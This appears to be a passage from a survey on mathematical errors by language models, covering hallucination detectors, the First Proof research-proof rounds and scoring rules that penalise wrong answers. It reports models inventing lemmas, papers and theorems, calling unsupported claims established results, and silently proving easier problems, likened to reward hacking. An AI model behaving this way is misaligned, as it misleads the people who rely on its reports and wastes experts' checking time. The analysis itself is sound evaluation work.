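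The scores are probably low because the answers were long. Farquhar and colleagues had asked for one brief sentence, whereas Li and colleagues told the models to think step by step and then compared entire solutions. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) point out in *SelfCheck-Eval* that two solutions can share nearly all their reasoning and end in different numbers, or take different routes to the same number. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence against grouping whole solutions than against semantic entropy itself. Grouping only the final answers would avoid the problem but ignore errors in the steps.

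Another remedy is to examine one claim at a time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version in which a program compares a claim with 25 new answers to the same prompt and records whether each one supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy of the distribution of answers across these three outcomes, so a claim that all 25 answers contradict scores zero, just like one that they all support.

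No detector was best for every model. MIND, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, did best on the two Llama models. For Qwen3 8B, the best detector was the model's own assessment of its answer, and for Qwen3 14B, it was a measure of how improbable the repeated answers were. On TheoremQA, a set of harder problems that require theorems, the best detectors scored about 0.8, while semantic entropy scored between 0.53 and 0.62.

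All of the more than 500 scores in the main comparison are above 0.5, although detectors that guess should score below 0.5 about half the time. Li and colleagues mention a common rule for methods whose scores may point in different directions on different tasks. If that rule reverses any detector that does worse than chance, guessing would score somewhat above 0.5 on average, and a score of 0.51 would not be evidence of detection.

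Muhammed and colleagues tested detectors on 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. GPT-4o answered each problem five times, and human annotators, assisted by GPT-3.5, checked one answer per problem. Only 137 were fully accurate, 38 had the right final answer but flawed reasoning, and 823 were wrong. The detectors did well at recognising wrong solutions but poorly at confirming correct ones, and special training on mathematics didn't remove the difficulty. Success at finding errors is easy to overestimate here, because a detector that flagged every answer would be right 86% of the time.

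Zeng and colleagues' detector reached about 0.82 on the MATH-500 problems. They also used its score to choose between partial solutions while a model was working. The model then solved 81% of the problems, about 10% better than with an ordinary prompt, so a detector can be useful without identifying the type of error. But none of these comparisons shows whether a flagged answer was nearly right or absurd, because every wrong answer counted the same.

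### Whether a competent reader is deceived

Plausibility also depends on the reader. Somebody who knows that eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries might accept (3, 2) after a quick check but would reject (40, −7). We could measure this by showing readers a mixture of correct and wrong answers and fixing the time and tools they may use. We would have to count both the wrong answers they accept and the correct answers they reject. Readers who accept 80% of both can't tell wrong answers from correct ones, while readers who accept 80% of the wrong answers and 98% of the correct ones notice some of the errors.

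Fluency can't replace such a test, because nearly everything current models write is fluent. Asking people to rate the severity of errors also has limits. In a set of biographies that Muhammed and colleagues used for comparison, two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was accurate (0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well (0.60) when they also had to separate minor errors from major ones.

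The test measures the risk of being misled, not the size of the error. More readers would probably accept (3.6, 1.4) than (3, 2), although the first answer does less harm. The test also can't show where an answer came from, since a near miss, a rule-governed error and an invented number can all look convincing.

### A combination that separates the types

When we know the correct answers, four checks are enough to sort most wrong outputs:

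| | Near miss | Rule-governed error | Fabrication | Absurd output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the correct answer | Small | Any | Any, even zero | Usually large |
| Rule predicts new errors | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | No rule found |
| Closer than mismatched answers | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Record supports the claimed work | Usually | Usually | No | Usually |

The types can overlap. Answers that are always 1% too high are both near misses and rule-governed errors, so we should apply each check separately instead of stopping at the first match. Some errors will fit none of the four columns. If wrong answers are far off and follow no known rule, but are still closer to their own correct answers than to the correct answers to other questions, they are related to the question in a way we don't yet understand.

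Only the last check finds fabrications. If a model without tools writes that NumPy gave 3.618 and 1.382, the numbers pass every test of distance, sum and product, and the model may give them every time. But the claim about NumPy is false, and we need a record of the programs that actually ran to discover that. We should therefore check the record even when the answer is correct. Skipped steps are harder to find, because a model that writes "expanding gives" followed by a polynomial hasn't claimed to run a program, so the record can't show whether it skipped the work.

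When we don't know the correct answer, we can still check necessary conditions and records, and ask equivalent questions in a different form. For (3, 2), the product alone shows that the answer is wrong, and asking about the matrix with rows (0, −5) and (1, 5) can show that the model copies the diagonal. Semantic entropy and the other detectors are most useful when we have no such conditions to check, but we can only use them to identify which answers to distrust.

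## What do language models make up when they write proofs?

We can measure how far a model's eigenvalue is from the correct one, but we can't measure the error in a proof this way. Each statement in a proof has to follow from earlier ones or from known results, and one false statement can ruin a proof that is otherwise excellent, so somebody who knows the subject has to read it.

In a project called First Proof, mathematicians do this for problems from their own research. They have solved the problems but not published the solutions, so AI systems can't look them up. The first two rounds took place in February and June 2026.

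### The first round

In *First Proof*, eleven mathematicians (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten problems on February 5. Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. Until the organisers published their solutions on February 13, anyone could try the problems with any system, and nobody formally graded the attempts.

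The organisers also ran their own tests with Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, asking for proofs that met the standards of the mathematical literature. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models could produce a confident proof for every problem, but only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct. At least once, though, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't solve a problem. This was problem 6, which asks whether a certain constant exists, and ChatGPT instead gave a correct upper bound of 1/2 on the constant, if it exists.

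Google and OpenAI did better with systems that the public couldn't use. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two versions of a Google DeepMind system that worked without human help. Most of the experts consulted considered six solutions correct, counting the better of the two versions' answers to each problem. Neither version returned a solution for the other four.

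OpenAI used an internal model with some human supervision. Its staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, or asked the model to expand part of a proof after experts commented on it. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems and at first thought that six were probably correct, including a wrong proof for problem 2. It withdrew its judgement of that proof six days later in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), citing the organisers' comments and further analysis by other mathematicians. Google and OpenAI together at least partly solved eight problems, compared with three for the public, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

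### Invented lemmas and false background knowledge

The mathematicians who set the problems also commented on the best attempts from their own tests. Problem 5, by Andrew Blumberg, asked for a definition in algebraic topology and a proof of a theorem about it. The best answers got the definition and the statement of the theorem essentially right. Their proofs followed the outline of an earlier paper, but some steps were sketchy or garbled.

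Other attempts at the same problem cited nonexistent lemmas and attributed them to the mathematicians Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel. In one attempt, the model invented a paper and credited the result to it. Blumberg calls these errors "serious hallucinations" and describes inventing the paper as "confabulating", meaning only that the model made it up. The errors may also be confabulations in Farquhar and colleagues' sense of arbitrary errors, since they appeared in some attempts and not in others, but nobody measured how much the citations varied.

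In problem 1, by Martin Hairer, the false claim came without a source. The problem concerns a random field, roughly a random function on a three-dimensional space. The Φ⁴₃ measure gives the probabilities of the field's possible shapes. Hairer asked whether adding a fixed smooth function to the field produces an equivalent measure, meaning one that gives probability zero to exactly the same events. For a single random number, shifting a bell curve by 1 produces an equivalent measure, but shifting a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 by the same amount does not, because values between 1 and 2 become possible.

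For the Φ⁴₃ measure, the correct answer is no. In some attempts, the model assumed that this measure is equivalent to a simpler one, the free field measure, which is true in two dimensions but false in three. It then reasoned validly from that assumption to the wrong answer. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) reports the same false assumption from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which called the equivalence "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" without giving a proof or a source.

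ChatGPT's answer to problem 1 relied on a note on Hairer's website and described it as containing a detailed proof. The note exists and states the result, but it gives only a very short sketch of a proof.

A similar failure occurred in problem 2, which Paul Nelson contributed. In the organisers' tests, ChatGPT correctly reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral isn't zero. The most important step was then to choose a function that would make this obvious, and for that ChatGPT relied on what it called a "standard Howe-vector existence result". Nelson points out that the condition it took from this result never holds, so the theorem it relied on can't be true.

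Sometimes the theorem is real but doesn't apply. Several attempts at problem 7 used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape. If one finite shape covers another exactly twice, its Euler characteristic is twice as large. For example, a sphere covers a surface called the projective plane twice, and their Euler characteristics are 2 and 1. The attempts applied the rule to infinite shapes, for which it can fail. One version of Google's system also made this mistake, but three experts accepted the other version's proof.

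### Solving an easier problem

In Problem 3, Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between a set of states. In the long run, such a chain typically spends a fixed share of its time in each state. Williams used certain polynomials to specify what these shares had to be. To rule out a trivial answer, she also required that the rules for jumping not be described using the same polynomials.

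The best attempts used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which builds the target distribution into the chain's rules, and the problem forbids this. Suppose a chain should spend two thirds of its time in state A and one third in state B. The algorithm always proposes a jump to the other state. It accepts every jump from B to A but only half of the jumps from A to B, because B should be half as likely as A. The chain has the right shares only because we used them to set the rules. The same method works for any target, so we learn nothing about these particular polynomials from it. Some attempts replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, but that still builds the target into the rules.

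In other attempts, the model replaced the polynomials in the question with a simpler, related family. Williams and two co-authors had already published the solution for that family, so the model correctly answered a different question.

Changing the order of a few words can also make a problem much easier. Problem 2 required a single function that works in every case, but some attempts used a different function for each case. Only some of these attempts included a note that this was a weaker problem.

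Misreading a question doesn't always make it easier. One version of Google's system used an outdated definition of a term in problem 5. The experts considered the question ambiguous and classed the answer as a misinterpretation, without checking whether its mathematics was correct.

### Correct steps that don't fit together

Problem 8, by Mohammed Abouzaid, is about a surface in four-dimensional space made of flat pieces, with four pieces meeting at each corner. It asks whether such a surface can always be smoothed while preserving a particular geometric property. The two best attempts correctly smoothed the surface near each corner, using essentially the same argument as the human proof. The next step was to join these local solutions along the edges.

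One attempt assumed that the regions around the corners and edges could be kept separate, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. The other attempt smoothed the corners first. That changed the surface near the edges, so the method intended for the edges no longer applied. Abouzaid says both errors can be repaired, but only with lengthy calculations.

The solution from Google's system was also weakest at the step that extends the smoothing from the corners along the edges. Feng and colleagues asked seven mathematicians about the solution. Five considered it correct and two considered it incomplete. None said that the argument contained an error, and they disagreed only about how much detail a proof needs to be publishable after minor revisions.

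### The second round

Nobody could verify how much human help the systems had received in the first round, so the organisers ran every system themselves in the second. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how four systems attempted ten new problems between May 28 and June 1. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and could use only publicly available models. Thirty experts then refereed the solutions, at least two per solution, without knowing which system had written them.

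One entrant was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model repeatedly and have its work checked by further calls. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) relied mainly on the same ChatGPT model. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its developers reported technical faults that affected its results. The editors reached these verdicts:

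| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because of a technical fault on problem 6. Counting the first two verdicts as passes, 17 of the 39 solutions passed. No system solved problems 4, 8 or 10, but each of the other seven problems was solved by at least one system. For problem 5, ProofCouncil found a new argument, part of which proved more than the corresponding part of the human solution.

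### Easy steps in detail, hard steps as "standard"

The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions explained routine steps at great length and passed over the hardest ones. One solution to problem 9 justified a step with "because (*d*−1)−*b* = *d*−*b*−1", which is obvious to any reader of research mathematics. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 also covered easy material at length, but its most important step was a single vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited several well-known works unrelated to the claim.

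Problem 3 shows how much can depend on such a step. Suppose we toss several independent coins that each land heads with probability *p*, and give them weights that add up to 1. For which values of *p* is the total weight of the heads at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights? If *p* is 0.6 and there are two coins of equal weight, both must land heads for the total to reach 0.6. The probability of that is only 0.36, so the statement fails for 0.6. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the statement for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They thought proving it up to 1/3 might be as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

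ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both tried to prove the statement for the whole range up to 1/3. Both relied on two lemmas that they credited to published work, but the referees didn't find the lemmas there. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. In ChatGPT's version, even a slightly weaker form of one lemma would have settled another open conjecture. Most of the difficulty was in the two lemmas, and the rest of the proof was straightforward.

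ChatGPT's solution to problem 4, a question by Larry Guth about maps between four-dimensional boxes, went further. It stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the result it was asked to prove, and attributed it to a numbered proposition in one of Guth's papers. The paper exists but contains no such statement. According to one referee, the solution "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

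In its solution to problem 10, Momus made up a definition rather than a theorem. It gave the wrong definition of the property it had to prove and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that property in the required setting. Its argument therefore had nothing to do with the problem.

Other faulty citations were much closer to the truth. ChatGPT's solution to problem 5 cited a theorem as holding everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with total probability zero. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem, and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 presented its central claim as a known fact, but the claim isn't in the literature. The referees spent a long time on it and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

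The instructions may have encouraged some of these inventions. OpenAI's prompt required a proof or careful citation for every intermediate statement and included the line "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which left the model little room to abstain. In contrast, ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4 was clearly marked as partial, and the UCLA harness's answer to problem 5 was marked as incomplete. The editors rejected both, as they did ChatGPT's invented theorem, so disclosing a gap did not help a system in this round. A third round, planned for later in 2026, might reward it.

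The systems also left out sources they should have cited. Three solutions to problem 2 closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them never cited it for the borrowed argument, even though they used its labels B, T, D and H, and ChatGPT's solution cited it only as background for a different part. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that Williams found the lack of citations "egregious". Tamara Kolda, who set problem 10 in the first round, notes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that both models had used a published technique without citing it there too. These omissions are the reverse of inventing a source, and they didn't make the proofs wrong.

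### How common are these failures?

According to the referees' notes on the second round, at least 13 of the 39 solutions contained a citation that was wrong, didn't support the claim or referred to something that doesn't exist. Three of those 13 still passed, because the referees judged mainly the mathematics and a faulty reference is often easy to correct. At least 15 solutions, including some of those 13, lacked a citation they needed.

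An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, observed similar failures while building a system that writes and checks proofs. They report that a "high percentage" of citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 contained an error when no separate program checked them. They don't give a figure, and they count everything from an invented theorem to a broken web address as an error, so we can't tell how many were inventions. They also found that models skipped the hardest steps and sometimes changed the problem, for example by adding an assumption or proving only a special case.

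For academic writing in general, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates may not apply to proofs, where a model can often avoid citing anything.

To examine how often that happens, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for proofs of problems 1, 2 and 5 from the first round and analysed eight of its answers. All eight failed. The answers contained 22 citations, and a program matched 16 of them to papers online. The other six were uncertain, but none was confirmed to be invented. Yet every proof relied on at least one important claim that the model did not justify.

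This suggests that unsupported claims can be a bigger problem than invented sources, but the evidence is limited. Eight proofs is a small sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker than the models that the First Proof organisers tested. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose the three problems because they were already known for these kinds of failure, and one reader decided which claims lacked support. Their program accepted a citation if one author's surname matched, so some invented citations could have passed. In one case it matched a work on representation theory to a paper on gravitational waves.

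### Which failures are fabrications?

A fabrication presents a result, source or computation that doesn't exist or was never carried out. Only some of the failures in these proofs fit this description, and checking sources would catch only some of those:

| Failure | Example | Fabrication? | Would checking sources catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented paper or lemma | Problem 5, first round | Yes | Yes |
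| Invented theorem credited to a real paper | Problem 4, second round | Yes | Only by reading the paper |
| False claim called a "fundamental result" | Problem 1, first round | Yes | No, because there is no source |
| Real theorem applied where it doesn't hold | Problem 7, first round | No | Only by comparing its conditions with the proof |
| Easier problem solved | Problem 3, first round | No | No |
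| Local steps that don't fit together | Problem 8, first round | No | No |

The entry for the "fundamental result" is debatable. A person who half remembered the theorem for two dimensions could make the same mistake in three, and we would normally call that an error, not a fabrication. But the model also called the claim an established result, and no such result exists. If it had written only "assume that the two measures are equivalent", the proof would still have failed, but a reader would have known what to check.

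A model that solves an easier problem than the one it was given hasn't made anything up if its proof is sound. It misleads the reader only if it doesn't mention the change. An and colleagues compare switching problems to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. That may be why the models changed the problems, but the comments on First Proof don't establish the reason, and in some attempts the model acknowledged the change.

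Human authors also leave gaps like the one in problem 8. Hairer's own note contained only a sketch, and the organisers of the second round had some of the human solutions revised after an expert checked them. The models' gaps are more unusual in where they occur. Mathematicians usually write "by a standard argument" when they expect readers to be able to supply the argument, but the models often used such phrases at steps that experts in the field couldn't easily complete. They may have learned to use these phrases from published proofs without learning when the phrases are justified, though none of these studies tested this.

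### What a check of the sources would miss

The simplest check is whether a cited paper exists. It would have caught the invented paper in problem 5, but not the "Quoted Theorem" in problem 4, because Guth's paper is real. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) treats these cases as separate levels of severity and places references that mix real and invented details on a third level between them.

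An and colleagues use a stricter check with five parts. For every citation, a model has to confirm that:

1. the web address works;
2. the title and authors match;
3. the cited statement appears at the stated place;
4. the proof quotes it word for word;
5. the proof meets all the conditions of the cited result.

Searching for the statement itself would expose the "Quoted Theorem". Comparing the wording with the source would expose the change from "almost everywhere" to "everywhere" in problem 5 of the second round. Comparing the conditions with the source could reveal that a proof applies a rule for finite shapes to infinite ones, if the proof cites a source for the rule.

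The second round provides some evidence that checking reduces faulty citations. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own produced them in seven of its ten solutions. ProofCouncil, which used mainly the same model but added several rounds of checking, produced them in two of nine. The numbers are small and the systems also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the checks. ProofCouncil also cost $3,186 for the nine problems, compared with $117 for ChatGPT's ten.

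Checking citations cannot catch a claim that has no citation, so Banerjee and Bhattacharjee searched the eight proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and had a language model judge whether each claim needed support. All five claims it flagged were real problems, but they came from only four of the proofs. The other four proofs used a real theorem or formula in the wrong setting, without any such phrase. They point out that this also limits a popular remedy, letting a model search a library of real papers while it writes. The search may stop the model from inventing a lemma, but the model can still state a false claim from memory.

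Catching a proof that solves an easier problem requires comparing the statement it proves with the one in the question. An and colleagues have a model do this word by word and reject the proof if it finds any discrepancy. To catch gaps, they require the model that writes the proof to mark every difficult original step and explain it in full, and another model checks that no such step is unmarked. When they removed this rule on two research problems in probability, each of which required a lower and an upper bound, the system proved the lower bound, which was easier, and only sketched the upper bound.

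## How should partly correct, wrong and missing answers be scored?

A test of a language model usually produces a single score, but the same answers can get very different scores depending on how much credit a partly correct answer gets and whether a wrong answer scores lower than no answer.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Most mathematics tests use final-answer grading, which marks only the end result. It is quick, and if the answer is a number, a simple program can do it. But it can't distinguish a sound method from an unsound one. If a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both 6s, it gets full marks, although the same method would wrongly turn 12/24 into 1/4.

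GPT-4o reached the right final answer in 175 of the 998 competition solutions in Muhammed and colleagues' study, but 38 of those 175 (22%) contained flawed reasoning. The model would therefore score 17.5% if only the final answer counted, and 13.7% if the reasoning also had to be sound.

Blind luck can't explain many of the 38, because the answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model may have extrapolated a pattern from a few small cases, or made a mistake that didn't affect the result. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the 22% may not apply to current ones. Final-answer grading also hides partial progress, because it gives zero to all 823 solutions with a wrong answer, whether the solution made no progress or only miscopied a digit in the last line.

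Some newer tests report the answer and the reasoning separately. *RetroChessBench* (2026), in which models reconstruct the history of a chess game and prove their conclusions, records whether the answer is right, whether the proof is complete, and a combined reward. A right answer with an incomplete proof can earn less than full reward, and sound deductions can earn some reward even if the answer is wrong. Leaving out the plus sign that marks a check can lower the reward but doesn't make the answer wrong. Of the 48 verdicts in the benchmark's records, 40 were wrong answers, none of them wrong only because of notation.

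*PHYRD* (2026), a test based on research in theoretical physics, doesn't accept a correct formula alone if the question also asks for its derivation. It accepts any valid derivation. A model that makes an error and then explicitly corrects it can still get full marks, but it loses marks for an unresolved contradiction in a required part of the argument. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, which covers any false claim, the corrected answer would presumably still contain a hallucination.

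Final-answer grading also relies on the answer key, and if the key is wrong, the grader may reject a correct answer. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a review found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. PHYRD's graders try to avoid rejecting correct answers by checking both the model's answer and the reference solution against the question whenever the two disagree.

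### Ways of giving partial credit

The simplest way to give credit for a close numerical answer is to allow a tolerance, like the 5% in Charton's matrix experiments. This suits networks whose wrong answers are often close. The base-24 Collatz network was exactly right on 99.76% of its test numbers, and a 1% tolerance would raise its score to 99.96%. A tolerance hardly helps the base-27 network, because most of its wrong answers are at least twice the correct result. To credit what that network gets right, a grader would have to accept answers that are off only by a factor of 2, 4, 8 or another power of two.

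Proofs have no such measure of distance, so graders often give points for parts of the argument. If every written step earned a point, a model could collect points by explaining easy steps at length and skipping the hard one. In the second round, First Proof's referees complained about proofs written this way.

Graders can avoid this by deciding in advance which parts matter. In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so for 51 proof tasks from 24 applied mathematics papers. They set 331 checkpoints, about six or seven per task, and hid them from the systems they tested. A valid proof that takes a different route may miss some checkpoints, unless the grader can recognise equivalent steps.

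The International Mathematical Olympiad marks each solution from 0 to 7. The grading instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* (2026) use this scale with a separate marking scheme for each problem. The scheme lists checkpoints that earn points, things that earn nothing, and reasons for deductions. Checkpoints can have different values, so most of the points can go to the hardest part. The grader must list specific errors for any score below 7.

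Other graders use verdicts instead of points. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) sorts proofs into "Correct", "Partial" and "Major Issues". A proof is "Partial" if it makes a meaningful step towards the result or has a gap that is not central. The four verdicts in First Proof's second round came from academic publishing, where an editor mainly needs to know whether a paper is acceptable and how much work remains.

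Graders can mark proofs written in Lean, a proof-checking language, without partial credit. In Vals AI's *ProofBench*, a solution either compiles or fails. The Ramanujan Challenge is more lenient. Lean lets users leave a step unproved by writing "sorry" in its place, and the challenge counts formal proofs that do this to import known theorems as "Partial".

### One flawed proof under seven schemes

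Suppose a question asks whether there are infinitely many prime numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, and asks for a proof. The answer is yes. A model gives this answer and the following argument:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and list them all.
2. Multiply them together, multiply the result by 4 and add 1. Call this number *N*.
3. None of the listed primes divides *N*, because each leaves a remainder of 1.
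4. *N* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so all its prime factors do too.
5. *N* therefore has a prime factor of the right kind that is not on the list, which is a contradiction.

Step 4 is false. If the list contained only 5, *N* would be 21, which is 3 × 7, and both 3 and 7 leave a remainder of 3. The other steps are fine, but the proof fails without step 4. The seven schemes treat it very differently:

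| Scheme | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 out of 1 | "Yes" is correct |
| One point per step | 4 or 3 out of 5 | Step 5 follows from step 4, but step 4 is false |
| Olympiad scale | Perhaps 1 out of 7 | The scheme might give 1 point for constructing *N*, 5 for finding the right kind of factor and 1 for finishing |
| Ramanujan Challenge | Probably "Major Issues" | The gap is central, though a lenient grader might call the construction a meaningful step |
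| Journal-style verdict | Reject | The main argument is wrong |
| Lean | Fail | No proof of step 4 can compile |
| First Proof, third round | As low as −1 | The model presents a wrong proof as complete |

As percentages, the first three marks are 100%, 60% to 80%, and 14%. Giving one point per step produces a fairly high mark for this proof because it treats all steps as equally important. The Olympiad mark is low because nearly all the difficulty lies in showing that the new number has a factor of the right kind. If the model had labelled step 4 as unproved, the first mark would stay the same and the last would rise to 0.

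Averaging such marks over many problems also hides how many were fully solved. Miao and colleagues report a score of 75.16 out of 100 for their system on the 51 proof tasks, but it completed only 20 of the proofs, or 39%. If every task counts equally and a complete proof earns 100, the system averaged about 59 on the other 31. A different system could complete 38 proofs, get nothing for the other 13, and have nearly the same average. Somebody who needs finished proofs would find the second system almost twice as useful, but somebody willing to repair drafts might prefer the first, depending on how hard the repairs are. RetroChessBench accordingly warns that its combined reward is not a percentage of tasks solved.

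The number of passes can also be misleading if a partial result counts as a pass. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that their system Ansatz passed all ten problems from First Proof's second round. The system's own verifier judged nine of the answers to be full solutions. The tenth, for the problem about weighted coins, was a partial result. In the official second round, the editors had rejected ProofCouncil's openly partial answer to another problem. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues state that ten passes do not mean ten complete proofs, but a reader who sees only "10/10" wouldn't know that.

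### When "I don't know" should be worth more than a guess

If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model should always guess, because even a 1% chance of being right raises its expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

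They propose a penalty for wrong answers. The test's designer chooses a threshold *t*, the confidence that a model should have before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than abstaining if this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives the condition *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Expanding both sides gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, and cancelling *pt* leaves *p* > *t*. So a model gets the highest expected score by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

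A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3) and 9 points at 90%. At the 75% threshold, an answer that a model gives with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is −0.6 points.

We can express the same rule without negative numbers. If we multiply every score by 1 − *t* and add *t*, a correct answer is still worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and "I don't know" is worth *t*. A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer is therefore the same as giving "I don't know" three quarters of the credit for a correct answer. Whether that much credit seems reasonable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

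Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian national exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so with a quarter-point penalty for wrong answers, it gains nothing on average. This discourages blind guessing but still rewards guessing by anyone who can rule out one option.

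Kalai and colleagues also want tests to include the threshold in their instructions. Otherwise, a model that rarely answers when unsure might score best under a large penalty, and one that often does might score best under a small penalty, because neither has the information to adjust. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust how often it abstains and score best at every threshold. Testers can also check whether the model abstains more often as the threshold rises, as it should.

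### Two models on the same factual questions

SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, shows how much a penalty can matter. As OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains, a good model should answer as many questions correctly as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. The test counts questions that a model did not attempt separately from those it got wrong. In their article for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two models. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures:

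| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better than GPT-5-thinking-mini. Per hundred questions, it gives two more correct answers but 49 more wrong ones. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4 and o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51, so GPT-5-thinking-mini ranks higher.

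Even a small penalty produces the reversal. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%, so anyone who wants a model to be more than 4% sure before it answers should prefer GPT-5-thinking-mini on these questions.

Both totals are negative, so a model that never answered would score higher than either. The totals are negative because the threshold is 50% and both models were wrong more often than right when they answered. But a model that never answers is useless, so the total should appear alongside the three percentages.

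The comparison also applies the penalty after the test. If the models had been told about it beforehand, they might have abstained more often. A model that judges its confidence correctly and follows the rule should not score below zero on average, because it would answer only when it had more than an even chance of being right.

A penalty for wrong answers cannot change the ranking of two systems that answer every question, because the one with more right answers must also have fewer wrong ones. Charton's task-trained networks always give an answer, so a penalty would lower their scores without affecting their ranking. A penalty also does little to prevent an error that a model repeats with complete confidence, because it favors abstaining only when confidence is low.

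### First Proof's third round

In October 2026, the organisers of First Proof introduced negative marks for wrong proofs. They had a practical reason. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, they had found during the first round that some of the AI systems' solutions were nearly impossible to check. A system can produce a wrong proof in minutes, and an expert may then need many hours to find the error. Scoring both a blank page and a wrong proof as zero ignores the time the expert spends.

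In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), five systems attempted ten new problems from October 2 to 5, with 24 hours each and no human help. Each problem had an unpublished human solution of at most twelve pages. Thirty experts reviewed the systems' solutions without knowing which system had written each one. They gave separate marks for correctness, exposition (how clearly the proof is written) and attribution (whether it credits earlier work).

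*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1. A blank answer scored 0, and so did a partial result if the system acknowledged that it was partial. A submission counted as correct if its referees' scores averaged at least 0.5, so a "correct" proof could still contain small, easily repaired errors. An average can also hide disagreement. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's 0.67 on a problem about geodesic boundaries could come from three referees giving 1, 1 and 0.

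ProofCouncil, which had the most passes in the second round, again came first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on its own, without a harness. MerLean and Humanize were also harnesses, and Humanize used the open-weight model Kimi K3. Siege was a harness from Anthropic based on Claude Opus 5.5, and it declined to submit answers to five of the problems. The last column of the table is a simplified total that gives 1 point for each correct proof, 0 for each problem declined and −1 for every other submission:

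| System | Correct | Submitted but not correct | Declined | Simplified total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
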